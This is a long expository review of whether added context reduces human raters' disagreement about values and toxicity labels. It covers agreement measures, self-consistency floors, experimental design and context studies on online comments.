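# Does Added Context Reduce Disagreement About Values? Evidence from Human Raters

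## The claim that value conflicts depend on context, and how it can be tested

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge whether a comment is toxic, whether an action is wrong, or which of two chatbot answers is better. These raters (also called annotators or labelers) often disagree, and one possible reason is that they see too little of the situation. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the comment "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only those words will probably call them toxic, but the comment answers the previous message, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

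Two moderators with the same views on how people should treat each other online might disagree about this comment because only one of them has read the earlier message. Their disagreement would end once both had read it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, suspect that many apparent conflicts of values also arise because people know different things about the situation. Researchers can test this by giving raters more context and checking whether they then agree.

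### Raters, labels and added context

Several raters judge each item, which may be a comment, an action, a court case or the output of an AI system, usually by choosing a verdict from a short fixed list. The developer then merges their verdicts into one label, most often by majority vote or averaging, and uses the labels to train and grade systems.

Chatbots learn from such verdicts too. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid labelers compare or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict a score from those comparisons, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores. The scores therefore reflect the labelers' assumptions about a request as well as their judgment. Toxicity detectors have the same weakness. Xenos and colleagues ran an existing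 detector, Perspective, on comments that people had rated after seeing the preceding message, and its errors grew the more a comment depended on that message. They thought this was probably because the people who labeled Perspective's training data had never seen the preceding messages.

How a developer should handle disagreement among raters depends on its cause. If raters differ because they lack a fact, the developer can supply it. If they differ in values, a majority vote discards the losing side's view. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a scale from observable to subjective to help developers decide when disagreement is noise to resolve and when it is signal to preserve. This approach is limited, though, because a single task such as rating toxicity can include both comments that lack a crucial fact and comments on which raters' values conflict.

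In these experiments, added context is information about the situation that the researcher supplies with the item. The simplest kind is earlier messages in a conversation. Context can also include facts about the speaker, because whether a slur is hateful can depend on whether the writer belongs to the group it targets. It can also include the setting. Xenos and colleagues point out that an actor in a play about a murder may say things to a paying audience that would be illegal elsewhere.

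Moral judgments of an action depend largely on its intention and consequences. Klingefjord and colleagues cite a sentence from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments: "I pushed the elderly man in the wheelchair to the ground." Its label is "unacceptable", and few people would object. A reader who learns that the speaker had tripped, or that a truck was about to hit the wheelchair, would probably judge the action differently.

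Clearer instructions are different from added context. A researcher who defines "toxic" more carefully clarifies the question but gives raters no new information about the comment. Raters seem to want both. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by Huang and colleagues (2023) of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than half wanted more context, and over two-thirds thought that knowing the purpose of the labeling would help them.

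### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because they make different guesses about missing facts. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which can't be judged as hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it. Raters who don't know who the author is have to guess, and they may guess differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, classes such items as impossible because the data do not contain enough information to settle the label, however good the instructions are.

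Raters who picture the same event may still interpret the question differently. For example, one may take "toxic" to mean rude, while another takes it to mean threatening. Even a small change in framing can change their judgments. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which some raters decided whether an outfit fit a description, and others decided whether it broke a dress code that prohibited outfits fitting that description. Raters were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it fit the description. Fleisig and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people consider the consequences of their answer, such as a penalty for the wearer.

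Carelessness also explains some disagreement. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates systematic disagreement, which has stable causes, from random disagreement due to momentary inattention or fatigue. The random part may be large. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) that raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of that is carelessness, since a rater who is torn over a hard item may answer differently on different days. Either way, raters who are this inconsistent with themselves will not agree perfectly with each other, whatever context they are given.

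Finally, raters may have different values. They can know the same facts, understand the question in the same way, and pay attention, yet reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the facts differently. Developmental psychologists have long made this distinction. In *The Development of Perspective Taking*, Dixon and Moore (1990) read preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders stories about a little boy's misdeeds. To work out how someone else would judge the boy, a child has to consider what information the other person has and, separately, how that person's use of the information differs from the child's own. Added context gives raters the same information, but they may still weigh it differently.

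*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to counting how often each source of disagreement occurs. It examines 2,574 English tweets about covid-19, the US presidential elections and Black Lives Matter. For each tweet, at least one of five crowd-workers had disagreed with the others about whether it was offensive, and a trained linguist judged the most probable cause. The linguist attributed the disagreement to subjectivity in 1,699 tweets (66%), ambiguous language such as sarcasm or metaphor in 503, missing information in 360 (14%) and sloppiness in only 12. Sloppiness was rare partly because the dataset's creators had already screened out poor workers.

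The count is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that context will settle most disputes. The linguist inferred the causes from the text without questioning the raters, so a divisive topic was itself grounds for suspecting personal bias. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed with the first only moderately. About 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause of disagreement, and missing information was the cause most often found alongside subjectivity. The shares also depend on where the categories are drawn. Readers often miss sarcasm because they lack information about what the writer meant. If all of the ambiguous tweets are counted as missing information, that category's share rises to about a third. Disagreement over swearing, which the linguist counted under subjectivity, may partly be about what "offensive" means in the task. Finding out whether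 context would reduce the disagreement requires giving raters the missing information, which nobody did.

### The contextual claim and its rival

Klingefjord and colleagues write that values are "highly contextual". In their view, "a big source of disagreement" is that people live in different contexts. One person may live in a city and another in a small town, or one may be single and another part of a family of twelve. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord added that such contexts "demand different kinds of values". Averaging the values of people in the city and the small town therefore discards information about which value is useful where. Klingefjord and colleagues built on this idea in their own study, which asked people for their values one context at a time.

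The contextual claim goes further, holding that *most* apparent value conflicts arise because people have different situations in mind, and that these conflicts dissolve once the situation is fixed. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman do not quite assert this. They say a conflict may be illusory because the parties have misunderstood which context each value belongs to, but they list this after another reason, that one of the supposed values is really an ideological slogan. They also accept that some questions are "fundamentally about win-lose power dynamics" and have no reconciling answer. A later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), treats a dispute over free speech and harmful speech as a clash of reasoned positions that argument could refine and "potentially" reconcile. Argument is a different remedy from context, and success with one would be little evidence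 for the other. The stronger claim is still worth testing, because a developer who believes it has little reason to worry about whose values a system follows.

The word "context" is also ambiguous here. It can mean the situation that people are judging or the life of the person judging it, and a researcher can hold only the situation constant. A city dweller and a villager might disagree about whether to report a neighbor's noisy party. If they disagree because each is picturing their own street, describing one particular street should bring them to agree. But if village life has taught the villager to put loyalty to neighbors above a quiet night on any street, they will still disagree.

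Researchers who take the perspectivist view of labeling expect a good deal of this lasting disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues describe an older practice in which developers assumed that each item had one true label and treated dissent as error by confused or biased raters. Perspectivists treat the variation as information about the raters. People with different experiences and backgrounds judge differently, and reasonable people who fully understand the task may still disagree. Demographic differences explain only part of this. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Davani and colleagues (2024) in which raters' moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background did.

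Perspectivists also think context matters, and Fleisig and colleagues complain that raters seldom get enough of it. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how American adults evaluate political images, Sirotkina (2026) lists incomplete material among the sources of disagreement that better design can remove. She contrasts these with "irreducible" disagreement that follows party, race or gender, but warns that the two kinds lie on a continuum and that many items contain both. The dispute is therefore largely about how much disagreement remains after everyone has the same facts.

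Philosophers have long singled out disagreements that more context would not resolve. The encyclopedia entry *Ethical Relativism* calls an ethical disagreement fundamental only if the appraisals are incompatible even when the parties agree on the nature of the act. A researcher may not be able to secure agreement on the nature of the act by supplying facts. The essay *Moral conflict and moral reasoning* maintains that the abortion dispute comes down to whether an early fetus is, or should count as, a human person. Both sides could know every medical and personal fact of a case and still disagree about what kind of act it is.

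### What could happen when raters get the same context

One way to test the claim is to give raters who disagree about an item the same account of the situation. If they disagreed because they had imagined different situations, little disagreement should remain, though some raters will still be careless or misread the question. A large drop would favor the contextual claim, at least for that kind of item and that kind of context. It would not be conclusive, because a new detail can produce agreement just by making the case easy. If raters learn that the speaker pushed the man out of his wheelchair for a bet, nearly all of them will condemn it, but they will still disagree about harder cases for the same reasons as before.

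Disagreement may instead persist at about its old level. This favors the perspectivist view, because it is what we would expect if the raters had pictured much the same situation all along and weighed it differently. It does not prove that they hold opposed values, though, since differences in how they read the task would also survive the added context. A defender of the contextual claim can also reply that the researchers supplied the wrong context or too little. This is a fair reply when the context was a single earlier message, but it weakens as the account approaches a full case record. Defenders also cannot repeat it indefinitely, because no description of a situation is complete, and if they could always ask for one more detail, their claim would never fail a test.

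Added context could also increase disagreement. For example, ten raters might read that a man stole medicine from a pharmacy and all call it wrong. They then learn that his daughter would have died without the medicine and that the pharmacist had refused to let him pay later. Now some put the child's life first, others put the law first, and the group splits. The raters' values differed from the start, but the short version didn't require them to choose between the child's life and the law. Such an increase would count more heavily against the contextual claim than persistent disagreement does, because it would mean that the missing detail had been hiding conflict. Researchers would first have to rule out the possibility that raters disagreed more because a longer text is easier to skim or misread.

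If context increases agreement among raters on half of the items and reduces it on the other half, average agreement may barely change, even though context affected every item.

Many studies instead report a label shift, which is a change in the typical verdict when raters see the context. Xenos and colleagues, for example, found that the toxicity scores of about a third of their comments changed. Such a shift proves that context affects the verdict, but it doesn't show whether raters agree more. Some invented figures for ten raters illustrate this. The last column counts how many of the 45 possible pairs of raters gave different verdicts.

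| "Toxic" votes without context | "Toxic" votes with context | Majority label | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | changes | 21, then 21 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | changes | 0, then 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | stays the same | 21, then 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | stays the same | 0, then 24 |

In the top row, the majority label flips but the raters are exactly as divided as before. "Keep the hell out" might well belong in the row below, where everyone is offended at first and nobody is afterwards, so there is no conflict at either point. In the two rows where disagreement changes, the majority label stays the same, so a study that recorded only the majority label would have missed both changes.

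## How a change in disagreement is measured

To test whether context reduces disagreement, researchers need a measure that falls when raters agree more and does not change otherwise. Several common measures also change with how often raters use each label or with the number of raters.

### Agreement and the correction for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters choose the same label. With more than two raters, researchers can average it across all pairs. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, that percentage agreement can make raters look more reliable than they are, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each labeled a random 10% of comments toxic without reading them would still agree about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82).

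Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa (κ), which applies to two raters, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the expected agreement, the researcher multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds the products, as in the sum above. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

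Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the raters' labels would differ. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and on a graded scale it can treat a gap of four points as worse than a gap of one. When two raters label every item with unordered labels, alpha and kappa are usually close but not identical, because kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies and alpha pools them. James nevertheless calls them equivalent in that case.

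Researchers often compare these numbers with a fixed threshold. *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.57 for new toxicity labels on 1,983 Wikipedia comments. This is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommended as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, but above the 0.51 and 0.45 of two earlier toxicity datasets. A threshold may help a developer decide whether labels are good enough to use, but not whether context changed anything. That requires comparing two numbers, which can be misleading.

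### When kappa rises and disagreement does not

Suppose two raters label 100 comments without context. They both call 5 toxic and 85 not toxic. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater calls a different 5 of those toxic. Each rater therefore calls 10 comments toxic in total, so the expected agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Now the two raters see the preceding messages, which reveal some veiled insults, and both call 15 comments toxic. They still disagree on 10. Expected agreement drops to 0.68 because "toxic" labels are more common, and this raises kappa to 0.69.

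| Both say "toxic" | Both say "not toxic" | Splits | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 75 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 54 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

A researcher who looked only at kappa would conclude that context had greatly improved agreement, although the raters disagree on as many comments as before. In the last row, they disagree on six more comments than at the start, yet kappa is still much higher than its initial 0.44. Alpha has the same problem, rising from 0.45 to 0.69 between the first two rows.

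Conversely, context that showed most comments to be harmless could lower kappa without causing any new splits. An extreme case appears in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), where two raters checked whether 100 altered items had been changed in the intended way. They agreed on 98 of them, yet kappa was 0.00. One rater had said yes every time and the other 98 times, so the agreement expected by chance was also 98%.

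Kappa measures how consistently raters distinguish toxic comments from the rest, which matters for training a detector. The contextual claim is about the number of conflicts, and the share of disagreeing pairs is a better measure of that. But that share would also fall if bored raters started clicking "not toxic" on everything, so studies should report it along with kappa and the label frequencies. Some studies, such as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa. With two labels, this equals twice the observed agreement minus one, or 0.80 in both of the top rows, so it is percentage agreement on a different scale.

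Measuring agreement on graded ratings poses a similar problem. Researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which James describes as the proportion of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. If items and raters contribute equally to the variance, the correlation is 0.5. If context then makes bad items look worse and good ones look better, tripling the variance between items, the correlation rises to 0.75 even though the raters disagree as much as before.

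Small samples make all of these comparisons harder. Two coders in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) labeled the same 40 articles and agreed on 75% of them. Their kappa was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73. That interval contains both 0.44 and 0.69, so a study with 40 items could easily miss a large change or report one that was due to chance.

### How much disagreement context can remove

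Variance can separate disagreement that comes from guessing about the situation from disagreement that would remain if everyone knew the situation. Suppose raters decide whether a platform should leave up the post "You're dead tomorrow", and each verdict counts as 1 for leaving it up and 0 for removing it. If a share *p* of raters would leave it up, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly. Twice the variance is the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree.

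Let Y be a rater's verdict and C the situation that the rater imagines. The law of total variance says that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The term E[Var(Y | C)] is the average disagreement among people who imagine the same situation. The term Var(E[Y | C]) measures how much the average verdict varies between imagined situations. Revealing the situation can be expected to remove only this second term.

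Suppose half of the raters take the post for a joke between friends and would all leave it up. The other half take it for a real threat and split evenly between removing it for the victim's sake and leaving it up as a warning. Overall, 75% would leave it up.

| What raters are told | Would leave it up | Variance | Chance that two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0.1875 | 37.5% |
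| It is a joke | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| It is a threat | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Average of joke and threat | 75% | 0.125 | 25% |

Revealing the situation lowers the variance from 0.1875 to 0.125 on average, so a third of the original disagreement came from raters' different guesses about the situation. But raters who learn that the post is a threat disagree more than raters who are told nothing, because ratings from people who imagined a joke had masked the conflict over threats. If everyone had imagined a threat from the beginning, Var(E[Y | C]) would be zero and learning that the post is a threat would not change the variance.

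The formula rules out an average increase in disagreement only if the raters' guesses match the contexts that the researcher reveals. First, the proportions must match. If nine in ten such posts turn out to be threats, but raters guess "joke" half the time, the average variance after the reveal is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, up from 0.1875 before it. Second, raters who are told about a situation must judge it the same way as raters who only imagine it. This could fail if people who are quick to assume a joke are also unusually tolerant of threats, since their guesses would then be correlated with their values.

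### Raters who disagree with themselves

How often raters contradict themselves limits how much added context can reduce disagreement. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, measured this for hate speech. They had speakers of German and English label 96 short texts, half in each language, as hateful or not hateful, then again two to eight weeks later. The results cover the 22 people who passed every attention check.

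These raters repeated their own earlier label 74.5% of the time (κ = 0.49), and 72.3% of the time when the text came back in the same language (κ = 0.44). Two different raters gave the same label 64.2% of the time. Raters therefore disagreed with each other about 36% of the time, and with themselves about 28% of the time when the language was the same.

The two figures are connected. Suppose each rater has some tendency to call a given text hateful, such as a 70% chance on any given day. If a rater's two answers are independent of each other, then for each text

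disagreement between raters = disagreement within raters + 2 × variance of the raters' tendencies

If context gave every rater the same tendency but made nobody more consistent, disagreement between raters would fall only from 36% to 28%. A reader might mistake the remaining 28% for a lasting conflict of values, but none of it would come from stable differences between people. Disagreement within raters therefore acts as a floor, and the relevant change is how much of the disagreement above that floor disappears.

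The 28% is probably a little too high. One rater repeated only 20% of their earlier labels, which is worse than chance, and may have mixed up the answer options because the researchers had shuffled their order. Without that rater, the average self-agreement across both languages would be about 77%. Memory could instead make the 28% too low, since raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent. This is why Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran waited at least two weeks before asking again.

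The floor can also be much lower relative to the disagreement between people. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, answers to one of the controversial pairs split 63% to 37%, so two randomly chosen people would disagree about 47% of the time. On average, people gave their own less frequent answer to that pair only 14% of the time. By a rough calculation, two answers from the same person would therefore differ at most about a quarter of the time. This means around half of the disagreement about these patients was stable, even though everyone had the same facts, such as the years of life each patient would gain and how long each had waited. On the uncontroversial pairs,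 hardly anyone changed their answer.

The floor on measured disagreement also depends on the scale. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people use a seven-point scale to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rate them again six to eight days later. Of the ratings, 49% changed, but only 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. A study that counts every one-point difference as disagreement will have a higher floor than one that asks only for yes or no.

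In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed using self-agreement to explain why raters disagree. On their account, items are subjective if raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if raters also disagree with themselves. They tested the idea with 16 raters and 50 highly disputed items from each of four language tasks. Two researchers then sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories showed no significant relationship to self-agreement or to agreement between raters. The two researchers also agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on offensive language and 0.02 on a task about what words refer to. The proposal may still be right, but a low self-agreement score does not yet show that an item lacks context.

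Context may also lower the floor. A rater who can't tell whether "Keep the hell out" is a film title may guess differently from one week to the next, but would answer consistently after reading the previous message. Researchers should therefore measure self-agreement both with and without context, because a floor measured only without context could be too high for the raters who saw it.

### Same raters or different raters

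A researcher can give the bare items to one group of raters and the same items with context to another, as some of the experiments on toxic comments do. Each rater then sees an item only once, so their answer without context can't influence their answer with it. But the groups might differ in their values or in how carefully they rate, so the researcher has to assign people at random and recruit enough of them that chance differences even out.

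The groups also need the same number of raters per item if the study counts unanimous verdicts. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, found that two raters agreed on 81% of 100 texts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, but that after three more raters joined, all five agreed on only 56%. The figure fell because each new rater was another chance for someone to dissent, not because anyone had become more divided. The average over pairs of raters doesn't have this problem.

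Using the same raters in both conditions removes differences between groups of raters. Arhin and colleagues did this on a small scale, acting as the raters themselves. They labeled each text three times: by its offensive words alone, by whether any situation could make it acceptable, and by whether it would be acceptable from a member of the group it mentions. They expected these contexts to increase agreement, but their verdicts were unanimous for 61%, 58% and 58% of the HateXplain texts, compared with 62% for the dataset's original labels.

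The similar percentages are only weak evidence that context doesn't help. The team had to imagine the situations, and when asked whether *any* situation would excuse a text, each person may have thought of a different one. The dataset's original labels also came from three raters per text, while the team had five. Five people are less likely to all agree than three, so similar percentages may mean that agreement was better within the team.

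Raters who judge the same item twice may also change their answers because of the repetition. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and the correlations between their first scores were at most 0.24 in absolute value. When two of the raters rescored 250 of the texts, their scores correlated at 0.678. Some of the increase may have come from the choice of texts. The subset included texts whose first scores differed by more than 50 points, and gaps that large are partly due to chance, so they tend to shrink when the texts are scored again. If the researchers had added context before the second round, they might have credited it with the whole increase.

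Timing can have a large effect too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the raters labeled within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. The study was observational, and raters who agreed almost perfectly within a minute may have been conferring. Still, a researcher who collects the bare labels in one month and the labels with context in another can't separate the effect of context from the effect of timing.

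A mixed design avoids much of this. Each rater sees half of the items without context and the other half with it, and a second set of raters sees the reverse. Nobody judges an item twice, and every item appears in both conditions. But raters who have seen context change the meaning of a few comments may begin to imagine excuses for the ones shown without it. Researchers can check for this by looking separately at the first items each person rated.

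### Which items, and whether anyone read the context

Comparing different items with and without context would show little, since one set may just be easier to agree on. Even with the same items, the size of the effect depends largely on which items are chosen. Pachinger and colleagues examined 60 comments that had split five raters three to two, and found that missing context was a factor in only 4. They judged this from the text, as Sandri and colleagues' linguist did, so the number is uncertain. If it is about right, context that settled all four comments would remove only about 7% of the splits, a drop that a small study would probably not detect.

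If researchers chose only comments that obviously lack a crucial fact, they would see a bigger effect. That would show that context *can* settle disagreement, but supporting the claim that *most* conflicts are contextual requires a representative sample of the conflicts people have. If researchers select items because raters disagreed about them, they also need new raters for the bare condition. Otherwise, some of the disagreement will disappear on the second measurement for the same reason as in the Estonian study.

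These measurements are only meaningful if raters read the context. Suppose every rater first calls the comment "Keep the hell out" toxic. If half of them then read the previous message and change their ratings while the other half ignore it, the group will split evenly, and the study will report that context created disagreement. This is a realistic worry, since 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second round of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study failed a check on whether they had read the instructions.

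Attention checks catch some of these people. Boerstler and colleagues included patients who would lose years of life from a transplant, and excluded any session in which someone gave such a patient the kidney. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used pairs of identical texts, which raters gave the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. But a rater can pass checks like these and still ignore the message above a comment. A better check would be a question that raters can answer only by reading the context, such as what the two people were talking about. Raters who see only the comment should get an equally hard question about it, because removing careless raters from only one condition would make agreement in that condition look higher.

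### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would randomly sample a few hundred disputed items and recruit new raters to judge them in the mixed design. All raters would work during the same weeks and use the same definition of the label, since a clearer definition could produce agreement by itself. Each item would have equal numbers of raters with and without context. Some raters would judge the same items again, in the same condition, at least two weeks later.

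After judging a bare item, raters would also write down the situation they had pictured. This is the most direct test of the contextual claim because it shows whether people who disagreed had pictured different situations. It would also provide the proportions needed for the variance calculation. If half of the raters had pictured a joke and half a threat, the researchers could write both versions of the context and show each to equal numbers of people.

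The contextual claim would pass the test if, on most of the disputed items, the share of rater pairs who disagreed fell close to the rate at which raters disagree with their own earlier answers. If the share stayed well above that rate among raters who had correctly answered the questions about the context, different understandings of the situation could not explain the remaining disagreement. The researchers would still have to find out whether those raters held different values or had interpreted the label differently.

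## Online comments rated with and without the surrounding conversation

Online comments suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can show or hide the earlier messages without changing the comment. Since 2020, several teams have done this with comments from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and elsewhere. Most wanted to know whether toxicity detectors should be trained on labels from raters who saw the context. They therefore carefully counted how often context changed a label, but often didn't compare how well raters agreed with and without it.

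### How many labels change

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used 250 random comments from Wikipedia's Talk Pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of 23 crowd-workers judged the comments alone, and a separate group of 19 also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people from each group judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. A later experiment, Judgment Sieve, reused these comments.

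Without context, 11 comments counted as toxic, and with context 16 did. Nine comments gained the toxic label and four lost it, so 13 labels (5.2%) changed. One of the four included the words "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Raters called it toxic only when they couldn't see that the writer was asking how people might misread a flame on a gay pride emblem.

Some of these labels would probably have changed even if neither group had seen any context. If 30% of crowd-workers would call a comment toxic, the majority in a group of three will call it toxic about 22% of the time, so two separate groups of three will give it opposite labels about a third of the time. A second group without context would have shown how many of the 13 changes were due to chance.

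The direction of the change is also uncertain in so small a sample. If changed labels were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time, though Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a significant rise in toxicity. Their larger dataset is better evidence of a rise. Crowd-workers called 0.6% of 10,000 random comments toxic when they judged them without context, and 1.5% of another 10,000 when they judged them with context. Since these were different comments, the researchers couldn't count how many labels changed.

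Xenos and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Wikipedia study, ran a larger comparison of the same comments with and without context. They took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a dataset in which ten raters had judged each post without context, and recruited five new raters per post who also read the post before it. A post's toxicity score was the share of its raters who called it toxic. With context, the score fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. When the researchers reduced the scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", 94.7% of posts kept their label.

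The 33.9% of scores that changed overstates the effect of context, because five raters often can't reproduce a score that came from ten. If one rater in ten called a post toxic, its score was 10%, but the nearest scores that five raters can produce are 0% and 20%. The smaller number of raters also makes scores fall more often than they rise. If 2% of people would find a post toxic whether or not they had seen the previous one, ten raters would be almost twice as likely as five to include one of those people, so the score would fall about 17% of the time and rise only about 9% of the time. Context probably did lower toxicity ratings somewhat, because the toxic/not toxic labels moved in the same direction and are much less affected by this problem, but the raw scores exaggerate how much more often ratings fell than rose. The two sets of raters also worked for different projects on different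 platforms, which could account for some of the changes.

Context reduced the share of comments rated abusive most in a study of Twitter, *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021). Mechanical Turk workers labeled 8,018 tweets after reading the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labeled the same tweets alone. A majority of three raters judged 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it.

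Raters who saw only the tweet relied heavily on swearing to judge whether it was abusive. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. For example, "I'm fucking hanging up now" was a joking reply to someone who was planning to open a call with the same swear word, but on its own it sounds like the end of an angry phone call.

Menini and colleagues also point out that raters who saw the context called fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer: 12% after one earlier tweet, 10% after two to five, and 6% after six or more. Much of this difference was already present when raters read the same tweets alone, with shares of 20%, 18% and 14%. But context had a greater relative effect in longer threads, reducing the number of abusive labels by 42%, 47% and 56% respectively.

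*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined why these labels had changed. The researchers counted 1,070 changed labels, about 13% of the tweets, and one of them judged the reason for each. Context had been needed in 55% of cases. In 21%, raters had misjudged the tweet when they saw it alone, in 10% the context had misled them, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way. By this count, context provided necessary information for only about 7% of all the tweets.

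That estimate depends on one researcher's view of what counts as a mistake. One tweet called the US president "a disgusting excuse for a human". Raters considered it toxic when they saw it alone, but not after reading an earlier tweet that accused him of sexual assault. The researcher treated the second rating as an error. The raters may instead have thought that the accusation justified the insult, in which case context changed their rating because of their values.

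Labels changed most often for Reddit comments. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, had raters sort 6,846 comments into hate, neutral and counter-hate (speech that challenges someone else's hate). One group of 375 workers read the previous comment first, and a separate group of 299 did not. The label changed for 38.3% of comments, well short of the "most comments" that Yu and colleagues report in their abstract.

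This high rate is unsurprising for this dataset. Raters can hardly recognize a comment as a challenge to hate if they can't see the hateful comment it answers. With a third label, verdicts can also change in more ways. The researchers selected comments by searching for hate words in either the comment itself or the one before it, so heated exchanges were much more common than in a random sample.

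Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) found a much smaller shift in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*. Their trained raters judged 10,759 YouTube comments on videos about covid-19. They labeled 28.4% of comments inappropriate, offensive or violent when they read the whole discussion, and 25.9% when they read each comment alone.

### Why context raises toxicity in some datasets and lowers it in others

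Context made comments seem more toxic on Wikipedia and YouTube but less toxic on Twitter and in Civil Comments. The Wikipedia and Twitter datasets look much more alike when toxic and non-toxic comments are counted separately, although *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) cites their opposite results as a sign that the effect of context is complex.

| Dataset | Toxic alone, not toxic in context | Not toxic alone, toxic in context |
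|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (250 comments) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 9 of 239 (4%) |
| Twitter (8,018 tweets) | about 867 of 1,472 (59%) | about 203 of 6,546 (3%) |

In both datasets, a toxic label was far more likely to change than a non-toxic one. Whether context removes more toxic labels than it adds therefore depends largely on how many comments were labeled toxic without it. In the Wikipedia dataset, context could remove a toxic label from only 11 comments but could add one to 239. The share of comments with a toxic label to remove was four times as high in the Twitter dataset. If tweets had changed at the same rates as the Wikipedia comments, context would still have removed about 535 toxic labels and added only about 247. The Wikipedia rates are rough because one of them is based on 11 comments.

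The tone of the conversation also affects ratings. Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined 250 of the tweets whose labels changed. When the label went from toxic to non-toxic, the earlier messages were usually neutral (69% of cases) and the swearing was for emphasis. When it went from non-toxic to toxic, the most common reason was that the earlier messages were negative (42%). Menini and colleagues add that people who know each other well often swear without meaning to offend. A dataset with many friendly exchanges will therefore contain many comments that look worse alone than in the thread.

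Context raised the toxicity ratings of YouTube comments, even though over a quarter of the comments already looked unacceptable alone. Some of the discussions were very hostile, which may have made the comments in them seem more hostile too. Both raters who read "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" alone found it acceptable, but both who saw it in context called it violent, because the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress. With context, labels changed from acceptable to violent 62 times and from violent to acceptable 23 times. The raters had also labeled tens of thousands of comments before, so swearing may have misled them less often than it did the crowd-workers who judged tweets.

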